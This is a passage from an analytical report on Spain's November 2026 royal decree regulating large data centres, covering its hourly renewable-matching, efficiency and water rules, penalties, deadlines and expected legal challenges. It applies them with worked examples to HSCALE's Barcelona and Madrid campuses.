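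Structure Research reports that data centers are competing with homes for power during Spain's acute housing shortage, which intensifies the dispute. A new housing development and a data center may need capacity at the same substation, and the national surplus of solar power doesn't help if the local cables are at capacity. This competition affects Madrid and Barcelona more than Badajoz, and it could slow the later phases of either HSCALE campus.

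Local opposition has grown with the market. The campaign Tu Nube Seca Mi Río ("your cloud is drying up my river") has fought Meta's planned data center at Talavera de la Reina, southwest of Madrid. Fdez (2026), in *El mapa de todos los centros de datos en España*, calls data centers the most controversial digital infrastructure of the year. The opposition is also international. DCD's *Two days of anti-data center protests planned across Europe* reports days of action by the campaign Stop Dirty Data Centres.

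In its account of Spain DC's report, Tech Show Madrid says the industry enjoys "broad social acceptance". It sells exhibition space to data center companies and offers no poll to support the claim. Begoña Villacís, an executive at Spain DC, makes a better argument in El Español's *Begoña Villacís (Spain DC)* (2026), where she calls data centers the most strategic industry Spain will have in the coming decades. That may well be true for the country, but it is unlikely to persuade a town that gets the substation and a few dozen jobs. No protest against HSCALE's contracted campus has come to light, but the campus has no public address, which would make a protest difficult to organize.

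## Spain's November 2026 decree and what it means for the campus

On 20 November 2026, ten weeks after HSCALE announced its contract, the Spanish cabinet approved a royal decree that requires large data centers to match most of their electricity use with new renewable power, hour by hour. The contracted campus is almost certainly large enough to fall under the decree, and starting construction earlier doesn't exempt it. HSCALE probably has until late May 2027 to show how it will comply. The planned design meets the decree's efficiency limits, but the renewable power requirement will be harder to meet.

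### Far more permits than data centers

Data centers in Spain hold grid access permits for 15 GW, and applications for another 20 GW are pending. The ecology minister, Sara Aagesen, gave both figures on the day of the decree, according to Público's *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026). The total of 35 GW exceeds Spain's average electricity demand, which was roughly 28 GW in May 2026.

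The government expects to need much less. Under its 2024 AI strategy, it expects 2.5 GW of computing capacity by 2030, which officials translate into 3.5 to 4 GW of grid demand, according to BOE sin paja's *España activa el nuevo marco de centros de datos* (2026), an unofficial summary of the decree's text in the official gazette. The permits already granted would cover about four times that demand. The official conversion is also generous, since 2.5 GW of computers would draw only about 3.1 GW at a PUE of 1.25.

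The industry doesn't expect to use 15 GW soon either. Spain DC's forecast for 2030, which already looked too high, is almost the same as the government's 2.5 GW. Most of the permits must therefore belong to projects that will open much later or never.

Large projects by Amazon, Microsoft and others in Aragón could use up nearly two-thirds of the national estimate of 2.5 GW by 2030. Colliers forecast that the region would reach 1,608 MW that year, which would leave about 900 MW for the rest of Spain, including Madrid and Barcelona.

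### Permits that expire

The government had already acted against idle permits in March, with Royal Decree-law 7/2026. A royal decree-law is an emergency measure with the force of a statute, which the government can put into effect at once but Congress must validate within 30 days. This one took effect on 22 March, according to *Principales medidas energéticas contenidas en el Real Decreto-ley 7/2026* (Cremades and Wert, 2026). It mainly responded to the energy crisis that followed the conflict in the Middle East, and the grid rules are one part of a long text.

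The government made permits harder to get and keep because the old system tied up grid capacity and slowed the switch to electricity, according to the law firm Andersen's *Medidas extraordinarias ante el contexto internacional* (2026). Tech Show Madrid's *The government cracks down on speculation in data centers* (2026), which is almost certainly about the same decree-law, describes the new rules. A developer must put up a security deposit, make periodic payments for as long as it reserves the capacity, and meet a strict schedule of milestones. The permit expires after five years.

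These rules should do little harm to BCN1, HSCALE's Barcelona campus, because it is under construction. Its age could be a problem, since HSCALE's predecessor announced the project in 2022 and a five-year deadline counted from then would fall in 2027. But the date of the permit isn't public, and the five years may well have started later.

The rules are more awkward for MAD1, the Madrid campus. If HSCALE got its permit in early 2027, the five years would end in early 2032. At the planned pace, some of the 16 phases would still be unfinished then. HSCALE would keep the power reserved for the later buildings only if opening the first ones was enough to preserve it, and it would be paying for that reserve throughout.

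### What the decree requires

The November decree, Royal Decree 1032/2026, carries out an instruction in the March decree-law. It covers data centers with at least 10 MW of grid access and counts sites with the same location and owner together, so a developer can't avoid the rules by dividing a campus into small buildings. BOE sin paja lists exemptions for defense, civil protection, public security and operators of critical services.

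The decree's central rule requires 80% of a data center's electricity to be renewable, matched hour by hour. Under the more common yearly accounting, a company can buy surplus solar power in July to offset what it uses on January nights. With hourly matching, solar power counts only toward electricity used in the hour it was generated.

The renewable plants must also have joined the grid no more than 36 months before the data center starts operating, Winer (2026) reports in *Spain will make big data centers prove 80% green power*, citing the ecology ministry's press release. Without this limit, a data center could sign a contract with an existing wind farm, whose former customers would turn to gas. Electricity generated on site, storage, and supply contracts of more than six years all count toward the 80%. The ministry mentions exceptions to the age limit for solar plants, some biomass plants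 and plants with replaced equipment, but gives no details.

Winer writes for a marketing agency's news page, a weak source for a legal text. But his main figures match those in BOE sin paja, and Euronews' *España endurece los requisitos para los centros de datos* (2026) also reports the 80% requirement.

The ministry points out that renewable hydrogen already has to follow the same hourly principle. The decree seems to borrow heavily from the EU's hydrogen rules, which have the same 36-month limit and relax once renewables pass 90% of the electricity supply. Spain will lift the 80% rule for data centers at that point too. Renewables supplied only a little over half of Spain's electricity in 2025, so the rule could easily outlast a 10-year lease.

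For the first five years, a data center can reduce the amount of renewable power it has to find by joining the grid's automatic power reduction scheme. Sites in the scheme are among the first to lose power when the grid is under stress.

| | Standard rule | Alternative until the end of 2028 | Alternative from 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable share | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Hours that count | Every hour | Peak hours | Peak and mid-peak hours |
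| Among the first to lose power | No | Yes | Yes |
| When it ends | When renewables supply more than 90% of Spain's electricity | 31 December 2028 | Late 2031 |

To use the alternative, a data center must be operating by December 2030, according to BOE sin paja.

The decree also limits PUE to 1.25 and water usage effectiveness (WUE) to 0.1 liters of water for each kilowatt-hour a site's computers consume. An EU rating scheme, expected in August 2027, and a Spanish method that accounts for local climate are due to replace these temporary limits.

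A data center that falls short of the renewable rules pays up to €25 per megawatt-hour for missing the new-plant requirement and up to €16 for missing the hourly matching requirement. Network companies bill these charges monthly and settle the final amount by 31 March of the following year. The money helps pay power plants to stay available as backup. According to Winer, the authorities can also suspend a site's grid access for up to three years. A second decree-law, 41/2026, gives the charges and penalties the legal force that an ordinary royal decree lacks. Qué!'s *Multas a centros de datos de hasta 60 millones* (2026) puts the largest fine at €60 million.

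Separate rules cover data centers of any size that host the most critical public computer systems, such as those for health, tax or energy. The sensitive data and all copies must stay in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The operator must have staff and equipment for the service there and control access from outside, including during maintenance.

### How the decree changed after August

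The government published its first draft on 27 August, 13 days before HSCALE announced the contract. The draft applied from 1 MW and already included the 80% hourly rule. It was much broader on digital sovereignty, meaning European control over computing and data. According to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno plantea impulsar los centros de datos sostenibles, eficientes y soberanos* (2026), an entity established in the EU would have to run each data center, keep the data about its operation in the EU, and take measures to prevent foreign authorities from gaining access that European law doesn't allow.

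An American cloud company could meet the first two requirements through a European subsidiary. The third is harder to meet, because US law can oblige an American company to hand over data it controls even when the computers are abroad. The final decree applies its strictest requirements only to critical public systems. HSCALE's customer can avoid them by hosting such systems elsewhere and using the Spanish campus for everything else.

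On October 26 the government sent a revised text of the decree to the Council of State, which advises it on the legality of new regulations. Economía Digital's *El Gobierno revisa su Real Decreto y da poderes a Red Eléctrica* (2026) reported that the revision softened some of the renewable requirements but let the grid operator disconnect data centers without compensation. The alternative in the table comes from this revision.

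HSCALE and its customer could have read the August draft before they announced their contract, but they had probably agreed on most of the terms by then. Long leases often state who pays when the law changes. If this one doesn't, the two companies may already be arguing about who should pay.

### The rules applied to a 50 MW campus

Take a campus with an IT load of 50 MW, the size HSCALE plans for BCN1, and the PUE of 1.2 that it advertises. At full load it uses 60 MWh every hour. The renewable requirement is

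60 MWh × 80% = 48 MWh in each hour.

Suppose HSCALE relied on a solar farm that produced 96 MWh an hour for 12 hours and nothing for the other 12. It would supply 1,152 MWh a day, exactly 80% of what the campus used. That would pass a daily or yearly test, but with hourly matching the campus would have no renewable power for half the day.

A battery could fill the gap. It would have to store

48 MWh × 12 hours = 576 MWh,

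before losses. At an assumed €150 per kilowatt-hour of storage, the battery would cost about €86 million, a tenth of HSCALE's whole construction budget. December days are also shorter and cloudier than this example, so solar and batteries alone would be a poor way to comply. Adding wind power would help a lot because it also blows at night, although there would still be calm nights.

Without the battery, the campus would fail only the hourly test if the solar farm is new enough, falling short by 48 MWh in each of 12 hours a day. That is about 210,000 MWh a year, and at €16 per MWh the charge is about €3.4 million. The battery would cost as much as around 25 years of charges. A battery can earn money in other ways, but few companies would build one this size just to avoid the charge.

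If the campus had no qualifying renewable power at all, it would miss both tests. Assuming that the full charges apply to every missing megawatt-hour, it would pay

420,480 MWh × €41 = about €17 million a year.

That is about $20 million, or 20% to 30% of the yearly rent on HSCALE's contract if it runs for 10 to 15 years. It would have raised the campus's wholesale power bill by three-quarters at early-2026 prices, but by only a fifth at October prices.

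The most important question about the decree is therefore whether a company can pay instead of complying. BOE sin paja describes the charges as an alternative to meeting the 80% targets. If so, the decree works much like a tax, and a large cloud company could afford it. Winer describes the charges and the sanctions as two separate costs of missing the targets. If Winer is right, a company that paid every month could still lose its grid access, and no lender would accept that risk on a billion-dollar campus. The decree-law probably reserves suspension for serious or repeated breaches, but this is a guess.

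How the 80% is counted also matters. The August announcement referred to 80% of consumption in "every hour of operation". A less strict reading would add up the renewable power that matched consumption in each hour and require the total to reach 80% of the year's consumption. The campus could then make up for a windless night with hours in which renewables covered everything it used.

The alternative is much easier to meet. The campus would need 36 MWh of new renewable power an hour in peak hours until the end of 2028, and 42 MWh an hour in peak and mid-peak hours from 2029. If the decree used the same hours as Spain's standard household tariff, which has eight peak hours each weekday, the weekly requirement would be 1,440 MWh instead of 8,064 MWh, rising to about 3,360 MWh from 2029. Large users have more complicated tariffs, so the real figures will differ somewhat.

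The drawback is a less reliable connection. Backup power can keep the computers running during a disconnection, but a provider using the campus as part of a cloud region would still dislike the extra risk. AI training tolerates interruptions better because the system can save its progress and resume. Whether HSCALE's customer would accept this connection depends a good deal on what it wants the campus for.

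Aquila should be able to help supply the renewable power, since a contract of more than six years with one of its wind or solar farms would count toward the target. For a campus opening in mid-2027, the plants must have connected to the grid since mid-2024 unless one of the exceptions applies. The direct line from Aquila's planned solar farm near Madrid would serve MAD1 well in the daytime, but at full load MAD1 would need about 184 MWh of renewable power every hour, day and night.

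The efficiency rules are less of a problem. HSCALE's target PUE of 1.2 is below the limit of 1.25, which leaves a margin of 2.5 MW on a 50 MW campus. The PUE of T-Systems' data center in Cerdanyola exceeds the limit, as does the PUE that Pure DC advertises for Meco.

A PUE target is harder to meet in the first year of operation than in the design. Some equipment uses nearly as much power in a half-empty building as in a full one, which raises PUE. Suppose 4 MW of the campus's 10 MW of overhead is fixed and the rest rises with the computers' load. With only 12.5 MW of computers running, the overhead would be 5.5 MW and the PUE would be 1.44. HSCALE would need the regulators to allow for this or a customer to fill the halls quickly.

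For water, the limit on the same campus at full load is

50,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.1 liters = 43.8 million liters,

or 43,800 cubic meters a year. That is roughly what 900 people use at home. It is a strict limit for a data center, since sites that cool mainly by evaporation often use more than a liter per kilowatt-hour. HSCALE would have to rely on closed systems that circulate the same water, which suits the liquid cooling it advertises. Their extra electricity use on hot days could take up some of the 2.5 MW.

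### A campus already under construction

The decree also applies to projects that already have permits. BOE sin paja says permit holders who have not yet connected get six months to comply. Winer reports the same period for projects already in the approval process.

Neither gives a calendar date, but the six months end on about 22 May 2027. The decree took effect the day after publication. According to Winer, it had not appeared in the gazette by the early hours of 21 November, and Qué!'s *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026) reported on the 22nd that it was in force, so it was published on the 21st.

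By then HSCALE probably has to file documents, and the renewable power would come later. BOE sin paja mentions formal declarations and statements of commitment, and a building that isn't running has no hourly consumption to match with renewable power. HSCALE would have to choose between the standard rule and the alternative by May, perhaps before it hands over the first capacity.

The May deadline might not apply to BCN1 if its grid connection was already live on 22 November. That is possible, since HSCALE's website listed the last quarter of 2026 for its first capacity. In that case, the renewable rules might not apply to the first building either, because they mainly set conditions for connecting. But an expansion that needed more grid access could easily make the campus subject to them.

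MAD1 may have only three months to comply, until about 22 February 2027, because HSCALE was still applying for power. BOE sin paja reports that deadline for pending applications, but Winer reports it only for projects waiting for a grid-access tender, which would leave MAD1 with six months. A developer that can't comply can give up its grid rights without losing its financial guarantees, so HSCALE could abandon a weak application cheaply.

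The efficiency rules follow a different schedule. Sites that connect before 2029 move to the general regime in January 2032, according to BOE sin paja. This probably means that a campus opening in 2027 can follow the temporary limits until then, even though the EU scheme is due in August 2027. HSCALE would then not have to redesign buildings that are nearly finished.

The alternative is also less valuable because its easier renewable targets are temporary. A campus that opened in mid-2027 would have them for a little over four years. From late 2031 it would have to meet the full 80%, with six years left on a 10-year lease or 11 on a 15-year one. HSCALE can use that time to build or contract for wind power and storage, but its lenders will want a plan well before 2031.

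The customer would normally pay the charges and the price of renewable contracts through its electricity bill. The developer usually holds the grid permit, so a suspension would hurt HSCALE. Each company needs the other to comply, and both have good reason to settle the details before May.

The decree could also help HSCALE a little. Economía Digital's *Los centros de datos de ACS, Ferrovial y Merlin* (2026) reported that the decree could raise costs and delay expansion at three large Spanish companies. If it delays projects that haven't started, campuses nearly ready for customers will become scarcer and more valuable. Speculators who give up their permits would also free some capacity that MAD1 could use. The cabinet approved Spain's grid plan to 2030 at the same meeting, according to La Moncloa's *El Gobierno impulsa la transición energética, la competitividad y la soberanía científica*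 (2026), but new lines take years to build.

### Who would pay for the new demand

The government's main argument is that data centers would raise electricity prices for all users because Spain would need gas plants more often when solar output falls. A data center uses about the same amount of power at midnight as at noon. Europa Press' *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026) put the increase that the decree was meant to avoid at €5 billion.

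The headline doesn't specify whether the €5 billion is an annual figure. If it is, it amounts to about €20 per megawatt-hour, since Spain uses roughly 245 million MWh a year. That would be a large increase over the €44 average of early 2026 and would presumably require far more data centers than Spain has now. At full load, 4 GW of demand would use about 35 million MWh a year, or 14% of current consumption. All 15 GW would use 131 million MWh, more than half of current consumption.

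The general argument is sound even if the figure is uncertain. But data centers contributed very little to October's high prices. The decree can limit how often Spain needs gas, but not the price of gas.

The industry replies that the government is discriminating against it. El Español's *El sector de los centros de datos rechaza el remozado 'decretazo'* (2026) reported this complaint in October, along with doubts about whether the procedure is legal. A chemical plant that runs day and night, for example, doesn't have to find new wind farms to cover every hour of its consumption. The government answers that a factory burns less fuel when it switches from gas to electricity, while a new data center doesn't replace any fossil fuel use.

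That distinction is reasonable for a factory that is switching, but it doesn't explain why a new factory should be treated differently from a new data center. The comparison with hydrogen is even weaker, because a hydrogen producer only has to follow the hourly rule if it wants to sell its product as renewable. A data center has to follow the rule to use the grid, even if it never describes itself as green.

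Companies in the sector also called the decree a "de facto ban", and Begoña Villacís of Spain DC said nobody could meet the requirements of the earlier text. The worked example suggests that this was too strong, at least for the final version. Meeting 80% in every hour would be very expensive, but the alternative is much less demanding. One unnamed critic said the government was letting data centers "choose the rope" to hang themselves with. For a bank or hospital that needs constant service, the risk of being disconnected first may be as bad as the renewable rule.

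Economía Digital's *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026) warned in its headline that the decree threatened €67 billion of investment. The figure is almost identical to the €66.9 billion that Spain DC forecasts for the whole sector by 2030. If it comes from that forecast, it counts every planned data center as at risk, including those that already have power and customers. The true loss would be smaller, and some of the forecast investment was never likely to happen.

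The sector also said in October that investment was already moving to other countries, according to Economía Digital's *Los centros de datos ven inviable el nuevo decreto* (2026). This is plausible, because a cloud company can place AI work in several countries and Spain's rules are unusually demanding. HSCALE's contract is weak evidence against this claim. The customer let HSCALE announce the contract after the draft decree came out, but the campus was already half-built and could hardly have been moved to another country.

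Some environmental groups wanted a tougher decree. Fundación Renovables' *Alegaciones al proyecto del Real Decreto* (2026) asked the government to make the August draft more ambitious. The foundation counted about 12 GW of existing permits, four to five times the national target, and argued that Spain should free unused capacity before granting more. The March decree-law already frees some capacity, but only as milestones pass and permits expire. Forcing all permit holders to commit by May could work faster, though the government hasn't presented it that way.

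### The courts and the election

El Español's *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026) reported that the decree conflicted with the Council of State's opinion on more than ten points. The government doesn't have to follow the Council's advice, and a conflict doesn't make a regulation unlawful, but it does give opponents and judges a list of possible weaknesses.

The sector also wanted the competition regulator, the CNMC, to examine the October text. CNMC's *RD eficiencia energética y sostenibilidad centros de datos* covers an earlier proposal, which the regulator received in November 2025. The request has some merit, because the rule on disconnecting data centers first appeared after the public consultation had closed. Courts can annul a regulation if the government changed it substantially without consulting again, but they don't do so for every late change.

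Spain DC said it would challenge the decree in court on the day the cabinet approved it. El Español's *El sector mantiene el rechazo al decreto de los centros de datos* (2026) reported that the sector would also ask judges to suspend the rules during the case. Challenges to cabinet decrees go to the Supreme Court and usually take more than a year. The Court rarely suspends general regulations, because it has to weigh the companies' losses against the public interest. Data center companies could argue that a permit lost in 2027 would be hard to recover in 2029, which is a fairly good reason for a suspension.

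A new government could change the decree sooner. The cabinet approved it nine days before the general election of 29 November, and a poll that Qué! reported a week before the vote projected that right-wing parties would win 194 of the 350 seats in Congress. El Español's *La regulación de los centros de datos* (2026) expected about three months of uncertainty if the election brought a change of government, and said the wait was already delaying investment. Data center companies doubted, though, that a new government would be able to repeal the decree.

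A new cabinet could replace the royal decree without a vote in Congress, because it is an ordinary regulation. The replacement would still have to go through consultation and the Council of State. The March decree-law, which instructs the government to set requirements for data centers, would be harder to repeal because it has the force of a statute. A new government could weaken the requirements quickly, for example by moving from hourly to yearly matching, but it would need a vote in Congress to remove the instruction.

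The charges and fines also depend on Congress. Like the March decree-law, Decree-law 41/2026 needs validation within 30 days, and the standing committee handles such votes while Congress is dissolved. Without validation, the 80% rule would formally remain, but with much weaker penalties.

HSCALE can't safely wait for any of this. Three months of uncertainty from the election would last until the end of February 2027. By then the earlier deadline for MAD1 would have passed, and the deadline for a campus under construction would be less than three months away. A new government would then need time to write its own rules. Unless a court suspends the decree or a new cabinet extends the deadlines, HSCALE will have to commit under the present text, and it may sign long contracts for renewable power that a later government no longer requires.
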